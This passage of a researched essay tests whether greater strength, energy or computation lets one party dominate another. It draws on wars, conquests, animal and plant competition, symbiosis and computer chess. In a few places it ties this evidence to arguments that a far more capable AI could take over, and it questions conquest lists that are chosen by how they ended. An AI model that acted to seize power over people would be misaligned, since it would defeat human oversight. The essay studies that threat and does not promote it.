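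This explanation of the trend has little support in the book's data. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the book's table, in which the two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of 173 wars. The weak won 14 of those wars and 35 of the 151 in which both sides used the same approach, so most of their victories came in wars that the strong should have won according to the theory. The share of opposite-approach wars rose from 6 per cent in the first half-century to 22 per cent in the last. If each type of war had kept its average result throughout, that shift would have lowered the strong side's success rate by about 7 percentage points, but the rate fell by 39.

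Some of the coding also depends on how the war went. Arreguín-Toft counts a bombing campaign that kills civilians as barbarism if it continues after damage reports have cast doubt on whether it works, so a failing campaign is more likely to be coded as barbarism, which he expects to fail. When the strategies changed during a war, he used the last pair. That places the Boer War in the same-approach group, because by the end the British were fighting Boer guerrillas by confining civilians in concentration camps. He argues that using the last pair makes the test harder for his theory, since it hides the strong side's earlier failures. But a strong side that loses with one strategy and then wins with another appears in the table only as a success for the second.

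Even Arreguín-Toft's example of successful barbarism is not a clear case. Russia conquered the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus by 1859 after felling the forests that had sheltered their fighters, but in a footnote he lists the same war among eight in which conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties or reforms, affected the outcome.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson proposed a different cause in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), a study of 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but became less and less likely to do so in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attribute most of the change to vehicles. A nineteenth-century army marched on foot and got much of its food from the villages it passed through, so its soldiers had to deal with local people and learned who they were. Soldiers who arrive in armoured vehicles, with fuel and food trucked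 in from a base, learn much less, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from bystanders, or to reward and punish the right people. States with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and states whose enemies had outside help.

In this account, mechanisation makes an army stronger in battle but less able to rule. But mechanisation spread during the same century as nationalism, modern rifles and foreign aid to rebels, and it is hard to separate their effects. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq to compare forces with different equipment. They concluded that mechanisation has to be judged together with how commanders use their troops. The debate was still open when Marius Mehrl studied the killing of civilians in *Rage and the Machines* (2023). Vehicles can help an army fight insurgents while making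 it worse at finding them, so it is unclear from the theory whether vehicles make civilians safer.

### Which resources count?

All these counts assume that researchers correctly identified the stronger side. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the standard ratio of national capabilities predicts how disputes end only slightly better than guessing. That could mean power matters little, or that the ratio measures it badly.

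Michael Beckley argued for the second explanation in *The Power of Nations* (2018). The usual measures are gross, meaning they count all of a country's output, people and soldiers. But a country has to feed its people, keep order and guard its borders before it can use anything against an enemy, so a poor country with a huge population may have enormous output and very little to spare. Beckley roughly estimated net resources by multiplying a country's total output by its output per person, which gives extra weight to wealth. He found that this measure predicted the results of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures did.

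Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42) despite China's much larger population and army. China had about 400 million people and perhaps 800,000 soldiers, so multiplying population by armed forces would make it many times stronger than Britain, at least if we leave out British India. But most of those soldiers were scattered across the empire in small garrisons that kept order, and China could not gather them against a fleet. British steamships and guns controlled the coast and the lower Yangtze, and in 1842 the British cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid an indemnity, but Britain did not rule the rest of the country.

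Net resources explain only part of this defeat. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that in 1850 China's output was about four times Britain's and its output per person about a quarter of Britain's, so multiplying the two makes the countries roughly equal. By 1870, ten years after Britain and France had beaten China again, the same calculation puts Britain ahead by about three to one. Beckley's measure removes China's apparent lead in the first war, but to expect such a one-sided result, an observer would also have needed to know that Britain could choose where to fight.

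### Victories without a war

Strong states often get what they want without a war, and counts of wars leave those cases out. Denmark surrendered within hours when Germany invaded in April 1940. Two months later, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet troops under an ultimatum, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed all three. None of these conquests came near the 1,000 battle deaths a year that Arreguín-Toft uses to define a war.

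How often a strong state wins its wars can differ from how often it gets its way, because some disputes end without fighting. Suppose a strong state makes demands on 100 weak ones. Sixty give in, 20 fight, and the strong state drops its demands on the other 20. If it wins half of the wars, its success rate in war is 50 per cent, but it gets its way in 70 of the 100 cases. If instead 20 give in, 20 fight and the strong state drops its demands on 60, it gets its way in only 30 cases when it wins half of the wars.

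Weak states that choose to fight are also more likely than other weak states to have mountains to hide in, a powerful ally, or a population that would rather die than submit. Strong states therefore win less often than they would against typical weak states. But strong states also tend to avoid the hardest targets, which raises their share of wins. If weak states became more willing to fight after 1945, because they expected foreign help or had seen other colonies win, strong states would have lost a larger share of their wars even if their ability to win any particular war had not changed.

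Research on threats suggests that the strong get their way without a fight less often than the first version of the example implies. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Todd Sechser noted that states usually aim coercive threats at much weaker opponents and that these threats often fail. He reasoned that a weak state that gives in once may invite further demands. It may therefore fight over something small, and it has more to fear from the next demand when the state threatening it is stronger.

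### Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the most famous cases in which a tiny force overthrew an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Both were far weaker than the empires they attacked in numbers but stronger in weapons, since steel swords and armour gave each Spaniard a great advantage at close range and nobody in the Americas had faced cavalry before. Their few slow-firing guns probably mattered less.

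Cortés conquered Mexico with a mostly native army, not with 500 men. Many cities that paid tribute to the Aztec empire resented it, and its old enemy Tlaxcala first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. Cortés entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took its ruler Moctezuma prisoner. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove him out and killed several hundred Spaniards. He survived because Tlaxcala took him in. When he came back in 1521 to besiege the city, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that the familiar story of a handful of Spaniards leaves out most of the people who did the fighting.

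Before the siege, smallpox had also reached Tenochtitlan and killed a large part of its population, including Moctezuma's successor and many other leaders and defenders. The disease killed Cortés's allies too, but many of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children.

Pizarro arrived in Peru just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, may have caused that war by killing their father. Atahualpa had a large army nearby when he came to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca, but he entered the square with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed a great many and seized him. His army could have destroyed the Spaniards, but it did not attack while he was a hostage because command of the empire depended on him.

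In 1536, four years after the ambush at Cajamarca, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged Cuzco with tens of thousands of men. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city for about ten months, with help from native allies. Surprise can't explain their success, because by then the Incas knew what they were facing, so the siege is better evidence than Cajamarca for the value of horses and steel. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

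In the previous section's example of three unequal parties, the weaker member of a winning pair refuses to join because its partner could eliminate it next, but Tlaxcala did join the Spanish. It kept some privileges but became a subject of the Spanish crown, like its old enemy. Its leaders could see how many Spaniards had landed, but they could not know how many more would cross the ocean or how many of their own people would die of disease.

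Small forces with better weapons and organisation can therefore defeat much larger societies, and their victory can lead to lasting rule. In both cases, though, the invaders had local allies and also benefited from the unplanned damage done by disease. We can't tell from either conquest how a few hundred Spaniards would have done without this help.

### Lists of conquests

People who argue that the stronger party will dominate often list historical examples. Some warnings about very capable AI, for instance, cite Cortés and Pizarro, the Normans in England, the British in Australia, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks and Napoleon. But people who compile such lists choose the cases because of how they ended.

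We can't work out how often conquest succeeds from a list of conquests, because the list leaves out the failures. If 200 small, well-armed expeditions set out to conquer larger societies and one in ten succeeded, a historian could list 20 conquests. The list would be the same length if only 22 had set out and 20 had succeeded, a success rate of about nine in ten.

Many Spanish attempts at conquest in the Americas failed. The Calusa drove Juan Ponce de León out of Florida in 1521, and he died of a wound from the fighting. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four members of his expedition reached Mexico. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1598 and forced the settlers out of their towns south of the Biobío river. The Mapuche had their own horses by then, and they stayed largely independent until the late nineteenth century.

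These lists also rely on measures of strength chosen after the outcome is known. The Spaniards count as stronger because of their steel, and the Bolsheviks because of their discipline. The lists also use convenient end dates. Napoleon dominated much of Europe, but a coalition removed him from power within about ten years of his greatest victories.

A list of successes shows that a small force can take over a large society. Someone planning against a disaster may need to know only that. But to estimate how likely it is, we also need to consider the expeditions that failed and the ones that nobody dared to launch.

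### Why weak states now survive

For a long time the world was moving toward having only a few large states, as we would expect if the strong always absorbed the weak when they could. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the states that had existed at some time since 1816 had died, and about three quarters of the deaths were violent. The states most at risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals, as Poland did. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, so it may attack the buffer even when it has no quarrel with it.

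After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. North Vietnam's takeover of the South in 1975 is one exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition restored its independence within seven months. Meanwhile, the number of very weak states grew as empires broke up, so a shortage of easy targets can't explain the decline.

Nuclear weapons partly explain why stronger states don't always dominate weaker ones. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's people. With nuclear weapons, a state can lose every battle and still destroy its opponent's cities. North Korea's economy is a tiny fraction of America's, but an invader would have to consider whether any gain was worth losing several cities. Hirshleifer's 1991 model leaves out this kind of deterrence.

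Nuclear weapons do not always prevent an attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Both attacks were over territory, and the attackers had reason to think that a nuclear state would use its weapons only if its survival was in danger. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and others have survived without them. Costa Rica has survived without an army since abolishing it in 1948.

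Fazal attributes the rest mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted after the First World War and had the power to enforce after the Second. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against a state's territory or independence. The norm protects states better than it protects their governments. Fazal argued that strong states which can no longer annex a country may replace its rulers instead, as the United States did in Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003. Dan Altman found in a 2020 study of conquest since 1945 that states had largely stopped trying to take whole countries but still seized small pieces of territory, often hoping that the victim would not go to war over them.

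The separate effect of the norm against conquest is hard to measure. Conquest may also have declined because modern economies are harder to loot than farmland, or because nationalist populations are harder to rule. The second explanation would fit the growing number of wars lost by the stronger side. If the norm works mainly because the United States enforces it, weak states depend partly on the strongest state's preferences for their safety, rather than on their own ability to defend themselves, and their position could change if those preferences do.

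Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s, in return for promises from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so it is uncertain whether Ukraine could ever have used the warheads. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine's army stopped the advance on Kyiv, then fought on with weapons and money from states much stronger than Ukraine.

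## Do size and energy decide who dominates in nature?

Treaties, allies and nuclear weapons help weak states survive. Animals and plants have no treaties or nuclear weapons, so nature is a good place to check whether the larger or better-fed party wins.

### Fights between animals

In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker introduced the idea of resource-holding potential, an animal's ability to win a fight over something it needs, such as food, a territory or a mate. He reasoned that an animal that can judge its rival's potential should withdraw early if it is likely to lose. Researchers usually measure this potential by body size. *What Determines the Duration of War?*, which compares animal contests with wars between states, also counts weapons such as claws and horns, and reserves of fat and sugar.

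Larger animals usually win. In *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale*, the larger fish became dominant in 20 of the 25 fights that had a clear winner. If size made no difference, the larger fish would do this well in about one in 500 such experiments. In *Size-Dependent Agonistic Interaction Patterns in Juvenile Male Swimming Crabs (Portunus trituberculatus)*, large crabs fought hardest against rivals close to their own size, while small crabs avoided larger ones or submitted. Counts of animal fights, like counts of wars, therefore leave out many cases in which the weaker side gives way before a fight begins.

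Some animals may not compare themselves with their rivals. *Condition, not eyespan, predicts contest outcome in female stalk-eyed flies, Teleopsis dalmanni* found that larger flies won more often, but that a big difference in size did not make contests shorter. Each fly may fight until its own energy runs low.

Skill matters too. When hermit crabs fight over shells, the attacker repeatedly raps its shell against the defender's. Lane and Briffa (2020), in *The role of spatial accuracy and precision in hermit crab contests*, found that attackers were more likely to win if they could hit a "sweet spot" on the other shell.

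Some biologists also treat motivation as part of resource-holding potential, as *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* does. A measure this broad risks making the stronger animal the winner by definition. Body size avoids this problem because a researcher can measure it before the fight.

An animal that already holds a territory often beats an equal or stronger rival. Male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The zoologist Nick Davies reported in 1978 that the owner of a patch always won, after a spiralling flight that lasted a few seconds. When he got two males to treat the same patch as their own, the flights lasted about ten times as long.

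Maynard Smith and Parker showed how respect for ownership could persist between equally strong rivals. Suppose a territory is worth 10 points, an injury takes away 20, and two rivals who fight each have an even chance of winning, with the loser injured. If every animal fights as an owner and retreats as an intruder, and is the owner half the time, it averages 5 points. An animal that always fights would get 10 as an owner, because the intruder retreats, but would average −5 as an intruder, because it is equally likely to win 10 or lose 20. Its overall average would be 2.5, so it would do worse than the animals that respect ownership. Always fighting would do better if the territory were worth more points than an injury takes away.

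The same arithmetic would support the opposite rule, that owners always give way, so it can't explain why owners tend to win. One simple explanation is that most owners are strong animals, because strong animals win territories. In later experiments on speckled wood butterflies, males that became owners also tended to be more persistent fighters, which supports a similar explanation. In the desert spider *Agelenopsis aperta*, owners usually beat intruders of similar weight, but a clearly heavier intruder usually takes the web.

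Winning fights can let an animal dominate others, in the sense of controlling what they can do. On the breeding beaches of northern elephant seals, a few large bulls keep the other males away from the females and father most of the pups. But a bull rarely stays dominant for more than a few seasons.

### Why a taller plant gets more than its share

Plants compete by taking light, water and nutrients before their neighbours can. Ecologists call this competition size-symmetric if each plant's share is proportional to its size, and size-asymmetric if larger plants take more than a proportional share. *Six-Year Nitrogen–Water Interaction Shifts the Frequency Distribution and Size Inequality* describes these as the ends of a continuum, with competition for light towards the asymmetric end.

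Competition for light favours taller plants because light comes from above. A layer of leaves absorbs a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*kL*) of the light that reaches it, where *L* is the area of leaf above each square metre of ground and *k* describes how well the leaves block light. Suppose two plants each have *L* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, but all of one plant's leaves are above the other's. The taller plant absorbs 63 per cent of the light. The shorter plant absorbs 63 per cent of what remains, or 23 per cent of the total. The taller plant therefore gets 2.7 times as much light from the same area of leaf. It can use the extra light to grow still taller and add more leaves, which increases its advantage.

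An early lead grows in the same way in Hirshleifer's anarchy model when decisiveness is above 1.

Experiments on meadow grasses show this asymmetry. *The importance of competition for light depends on productivity and disturbance* reports that two species that caught similar amounts of light grew by similar amounts when planted together in fertilised plots. When a species that caught little light grew beside one that caught more, it fell behind in growth by more than the difference in light would suggest. Yann Hautier and colleagues tested the role of light directly in a 2009 experiment. Fertiliser made the tallest plants grow and reduced the number of species, but the shorter species survived when the researchers placed lamps beneath the canopy.

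Height has drawbacks, though. A taller tree has to build and maintain more trunk, and water has further to travel to its leaves. *Effects of Competition, Drought Stress and Photosynthetic Productivity on the Radial Growth*, which studied white spruce in Canada, notes that taller trees tend to be more vulnerable to drought. Much of the extra height is also wasted for the forest as a whole, because each tree would get about the same light if they were all half as tall. In this way, a trunk resembles the soldiers in Hirshleifer's models, who use up resources only because the other side has soldiers too.

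### Winning by surviving on the least

When organisms compete for a nutrient rather than for light, the species that needs the least may win. The ecologist David Tilman developed this idea into the R\* rule. A species' R\* is the lowest concentration of a resource at which its population can maintain itself. If several species depend on the same scarce resource, the one with the lowest R\* should eventually replace the others.

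Suppose a population grows at the daily rate *gR*/(*K* + *R*), where *R* is the concentration of the nutrient, *g* is the fastest possible growth rate and *K* is the concentration that allows half that rate. If a fraction *d* of the population dies each day, growth and death balance when

R\* = *dK*/(*g* − *d*)

Compare a fast-growing species with a thrifty one, both of which lose half their population a day:

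| | Fast species | Thrifty species |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest growth rate, *g* | 2 | 1 |
| Half-rate concentration, *K* | 6 | 0.5 |
| Net growth when *R* = 20 | +1.04 | +0.48 |
| Net growth when *R* = 1 | −0.21 | +0.17 |
| R\* | 2 | 0.5 |

While the nutrient is plentiful, the fast species grows about twice as quickly as the thrifty one. As both populations grow, they use up the nutrient. Once the concentration falls below 2, the fast species begins to shrink, but the thrifty species keeps growing until the concentration reaches 0.5. The thrifty species ends up with the whole supply because it can survive a shortage that the fast species cannot. An observer who measured growth or consumption at the start would have predicted that the fast species would win.

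Most tests have supported the rule. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites one review in which about 75 per cent of tests supported Tilman's theory, and another in which 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, strongly supported it. The evidence on land is much narrower. Almost all the tests on land plants concerned soil nitrogen at a single prairie site in Minnesota, according to *Differences in Light Interception in Grass Monocultures Predict Short-Term Competitive Outcomes*.

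One species does not always take over. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* explains that several species can persist together if each has the lowest R\* for a different resource. Even more species can coexist where conditions vary from place to place or over time.

The tallest plant can also lose to one that needs less light. Birches grow quickly on open ground and shade out shorter plants, but their own seedlings do badly in shade. Beech seedlings tolerate shade, so they can survive beneath the birches and often replace them as the birches die.

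### Lotka's maximum power principle

Some scientists have looked for a more general law connecting energy with success in evolution. The best-known attempt goes back to a 1922 paper by the American scientist Alfred Lotka, *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*.

1. Every organism needs available energy, meaning energy in a form that can do work.
2. Organisms that capture more of it, and direct it towards survival and reproduction, spread at the expense of others.
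3. If some energy is still untapped, organisms that can tap it will also spread, which increases the total flow of energy through living things.
4. Natural selection therefore tends to make this flow as large as the constraints on the system allow.

Lotka illustrated the third step with farming. If people could make crops grow twice as fast, they could harvest two a year instead of one and feed twice as many people from the same land. The fields would hold the same amount of crops at any moment, but twice as much energy would pass through them each year.

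Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics guarantees that an organism without energy will die, but not that the organism with the most energy will leave the most descendants, since that also depends on predators, disease and how the organism uses the energy. Lotka wrote that where the energy supply is limited, the advantage goes to the most economical organism. His principle is therefore compatible with the success of Tilman's thrifty species and doesn't imply that the biggest consumer always wins.

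In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton turned Lotka's idea into what became the maximum power principle. They argued that successful systems maximise useful power, the rate at which they do useful work, and that this requires a compromise between speed and efficiency. In a simple example, a falling weight of 1 lifts a load *L* by a rope over a pulley, at a speed proportional to the difference between them. Useful power is proportional to *L*(1 − *L*). A load of 0.1 rises quickly but gives only 0.09, while a load of 0.9 wastes little energy but rises so slowly that it also gives 0.09. Useful power peaks at a load of 0.5, which gives 0.25 and wastes half the energy.

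*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) describes a test of whether selection maximises power in a Puerto Rican forest. Nancy Harris, Hall and Ariel Lugo measured photosynthesis and respiration at different elevations on a mountainside. They predicted that photosynthesis minus respiration, their measure of useful power, would peak at an intermediate elevation, and it did. But cloud reduces photosynthesis near the top and heat increases respiration near the bottom, so a peak in between could occur even if selection did not maximise power. The researchers did not compare the success of rival forests with different amounts of power.

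Competition experiments are more relevant because they show which species replaces the other. DeLong (2008) reported that the principle predicted the outcomes of published experiments on pairs of competing species. But Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, got a different result from a computer model of trees that divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood. The winning trees were neither those that took in the most energy nor those that could survive on the least nutrient.

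The ecologist Robert MacArthur proposed a rival principle, that competition minimises wasted energy. Waste here means unused resources plus the energy that organisms lose through metabolism and death. Ghedini, Loreau and Marshall tested this in *Community efficiency during succession* (2020) by growing 20 mixtures of six species of marine algae for ten weeks. Older communities wasted less energy than younger ones, but the waste did not fall steadily.

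Critics complain that the maximum power principle is hard to test. If a system falls short of the predicted maximum, a supporter can always say that some constraint held it back. Lotka admitted he had not established what "compatible with the constraints" meant. According to Hall and McWhirter, who support the principle, Odum sometimes said it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly. Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, found no widely agreed derivation and few tests on ecosystems. Supporters also disagree about what selection maximises. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, argues that Lotka meant available energy, whereas Odum later switched to a measure of all the energy that had gone into making something.

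### Energy and the expansion of societies

Odum applied the principle to human societies too. He thought a society that chose not to burn fossil fuels while they were abundant would lose out to societies that did. Hall and McWhirter note that fossil fuel use has grown nearly 800-fold since 1750, and they regard the history of human energy use as consistent with the principle.

In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris estimated how much energy societies captured, including food, fuel and raw materials. By his estimates, the most developed societies of the West and East captured similar amounts in 1800, about 38,000 and 36,000 kilocalories per person per day. By 1900 the figures were about 92,000 and 49,000. European empires expanded enormously during that century, as Odum would have expected. But conquest also gave them more land and materials, so some of the extra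 energy was a result of expansion rather than its cause.

Energy explains earlier conquests less well. The Mongols of the thirteenth century were herders who captured far less energy than the farming societies of China and Persia, yet they conquered both. Farmers replaced or absorbed foragers across much of the world mainly because farming feeds more people on the same land, even though early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the foragers.

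### When the weak combine

In many small human societies, the others prevent the strongest person from dominating. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected evidence of this from 48 societies, including foragers, herders and small-scale farmers. When someone began to give orders or take more than his share, the others criticised, mocked or ignored him. If that failed, they might leave him behind, expel him or kill him.

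Richard Lee recorded mild and extreme ways of keeping individuals in check among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari. When a hunter killed a large animal, his companions complained about how thin it was, so that he would not grow proud and treat them as inferiors. When one man had killed several people, the men of the community shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears, so everyone shared responsibility.

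Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it. The group is stronger than any single member, so these societies are consistent with the claim that the stronger party comes to dominate. But ranking individuals by strength can misidentify the stronger party. Weapons make it easier for the weak to combine as Hobbes described, since a poisoned arrow works regardless of the archer's strength.

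We can't tell from the survey how often such coalitions succeed, because Boehm was looking for societies that kept their leaders in check. In some of them, the equality was mainly among men. Other foragers had hereditary nobles and slaves, such as those on the Pacific coast of North America, who caught and stored large runs of salmon. A family that controls a good fishing site and a winter's food can reward its supporters, and those who dislike its rule can't easily leave.

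### Unequal partners

Size and energy also don't reliably predict which of two species living together controls the other. The lancet liver fluke is a parasitic worm that spends part of its life in ants. One larva lodges near the ant's brain and causes it to climb a blade of grass in the cool of the evening and hold on with its jaws. A sheep may then swallow the ant. The larva is tiny and gets all its energy from the ant, but it controls the ant's movements in a way that helps the fluke reproduce.

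In other partnerships both sides benefit. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, looks to biology for clues about whether people could remain partners with far more capable AI. He argues that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger side still needs what the weaker side provides or because the stronger side controls the weaker side's reproduction.

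Mitochondria supply most of the energy in our cells, but they can't live or reproduce outside them. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Since then, most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared. Human mitochondria have kept 37 genes, only 13 of which code for proteins, and they rely on the nucleus for more than a thousand other proteins.

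The cell does not fully control its mitochondria, even after a very long partnership. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed and not through pollen, so making pollen does not help a mitochondrial gene spread. In many species, some mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave it more resources for seeds. Many of these species also have genes in the nucleus that counteract the mitochondrial genes and restore pollen production.

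Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported in 2016 that the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondria entirely. It lives in the guts of animals, where there is little oxygen, and gets its energy without them. Many organisms in similar places have kept shrunken remnants of mitochondria, because these still help make iron-sulphur clusters, which some essential proteins need. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that do this job elsewhere in the cell. The other species suggest that a weaker partner may survive after the main reason for the partnership is gone, by providing one small service that the stronger cannot replace.

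Domestication shows that a species can multiply under another's dominance without its members living well. Mohseni cites Melinda Zeder's definition of domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. By numbers, domesticated animals have done extremely well. There are more than a billion cattle, while the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. But people decide which cattle breed, where they live and when they die. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one, and farmers kill most of those raised for meat when they are only weeks old.

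These numbers also depend on what the dominant side wants. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, and farmers used roughly a quarter of the country's cropland to feed working animals. Tractors and lorries then did the same work without needing pasture or hay. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained, although the animals had not become any weaker.

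The fall in horse numbers suggests that Mohseni's second reason is not enough by itself. People controlled horse breeding before and after engines arrived, and used that control first to keep many horses and then few. American horse numbers later recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

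## Does more computation or intelligence bring dominance?

A rider's advantage over a horse is in computation. That advantage is hard to isolate in ordinary life because the cleverer party usually also has better tools and more allies. In a board game, both sides have the same pieces and follow the same rules, so a researcher can give one player more computation and count the wins.

### Computation and winning at board games

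Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised the rating system that chess players use. If two players have ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, the first player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E*₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400))

A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 91 per cent. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point lead gives about 99 per cent.

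Elo's formula is a contest success function. It has the same form as Hirshleifer's difference formula, with rating points in place of soldiers. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show how to turn it into Tullock's formula as well. Suppose a program gains *c* rating points whenever its computation, *C*, grows tenfold. Its rating is then *c* log₁₀ *C* plus a constant, and substituting this into Elo's formula gives

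*E*₁ = *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*), where *m* = *c*/400

The exponent is the decisiveness of computation in that game. If tenfold computation adds 400 points, *m* is 1.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports an early measurement of how training computation affects playing strength. Jones trained about 200 neural networks through self-play at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, then matched them against one another. Until the networks approached perfect play, ten times the training computation raised their Elo rating by about 500 points. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time, although 500 points per tenfold increase implies closer to 70 per cent.

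Neumann and Gros did a similar experiment with Connect Four and with Pentago, a game of making lines of five. Computation was much less decisive in both:

| Game | *m* | Score with twice the computation | Score with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

They could not explain the difference, which may come from the games or from the shapes of the networks. The difference would matter a great deal if the players could win computation from each other. In the simplified version of Hirshleifer's anarchy model, a lead grows when *m* is above 1 and shrinks when *m* is below 1, so an early lead would keep growing in Hex and shrink in Connect Four.

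These experiments varied the computation used in training. A program can also use more computation during the game, by looking further ahead. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a small chess network was rated 1,658 without looking ahead and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. If we count playing without search as one search, that is about 320 points for each tenfold increase in searches, or an *m* of about 0.8. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation on single-player tasks, where the researchers constructed matches by comparing players' scores.

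Jones noticed that his two-thirds rule matches a simple lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proved more generally that anyone who makes independent attempts at a problem and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts.

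Liu and colleagues applied this yardstick to AI agents, systems that use tools and revise their own work. They gave four agents fourteen open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. Several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at first, but all of them fell below that rate by the end. By then, starting afresh several times would have worked better than carrying on. On tasks from a programming contest, the agents levelled off within a day, while the best human contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. The researchers take this as evidence that the contestants, unlike the agents, were still learning about the problem.

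Perfect play also limits how much extra computation can help. Jones's best networks could not improve on it, so once both players have reached it, even a thousandfold lead in computation gives no advantage. Harder games take more computation to reach that limit. Each time Jones added a row and a column to the Hex board, the computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold.

### How much material can skill replace?

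Chess players have long evened out unequal games by having the stronger player start without a piece. Leela Chess Zero, a free program developed by volunteers, now has versions for playing people when it starts without a piece. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test in which 19 strong players faced Leela for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166, while playing at blitz speed and facing up to twelve people at once. Kaufman estimates that to break even against Leela in slow chess, a player needs a rating of about 2,400 (international master level) with an extra rook, or about 2,600 (strong grandmaster level) with an extra knight.

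The human players' thinking time makes a bigger difference. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela started a rook down against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman calculates that it performed about 600 rating points better than in Jerusalem. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so most of that gap probably comes from how much time its opponents had to think.

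Famous players have also lost with extra material. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. He drew a match with an extra queen at an even faster speed. Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster, won one game, drew seven and lost six with an extra knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

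In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine international masters tried. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman expects each extra minute on the clock to noticeably weaken Leela's results.

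The people who beat Leela in Jerusalem exchanged pieces until they reached a simple endgame, where their extra material won and there was little left to calculate. Leela won its games by keeping the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake. A skilled player needs complications to exploit, and a big enough material advantage leaves none. No engine can save a lone king against a king and queen if the opponent knows the standard method, which beginners learn in an afternoon.

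### Why do people dominate stronger animals?

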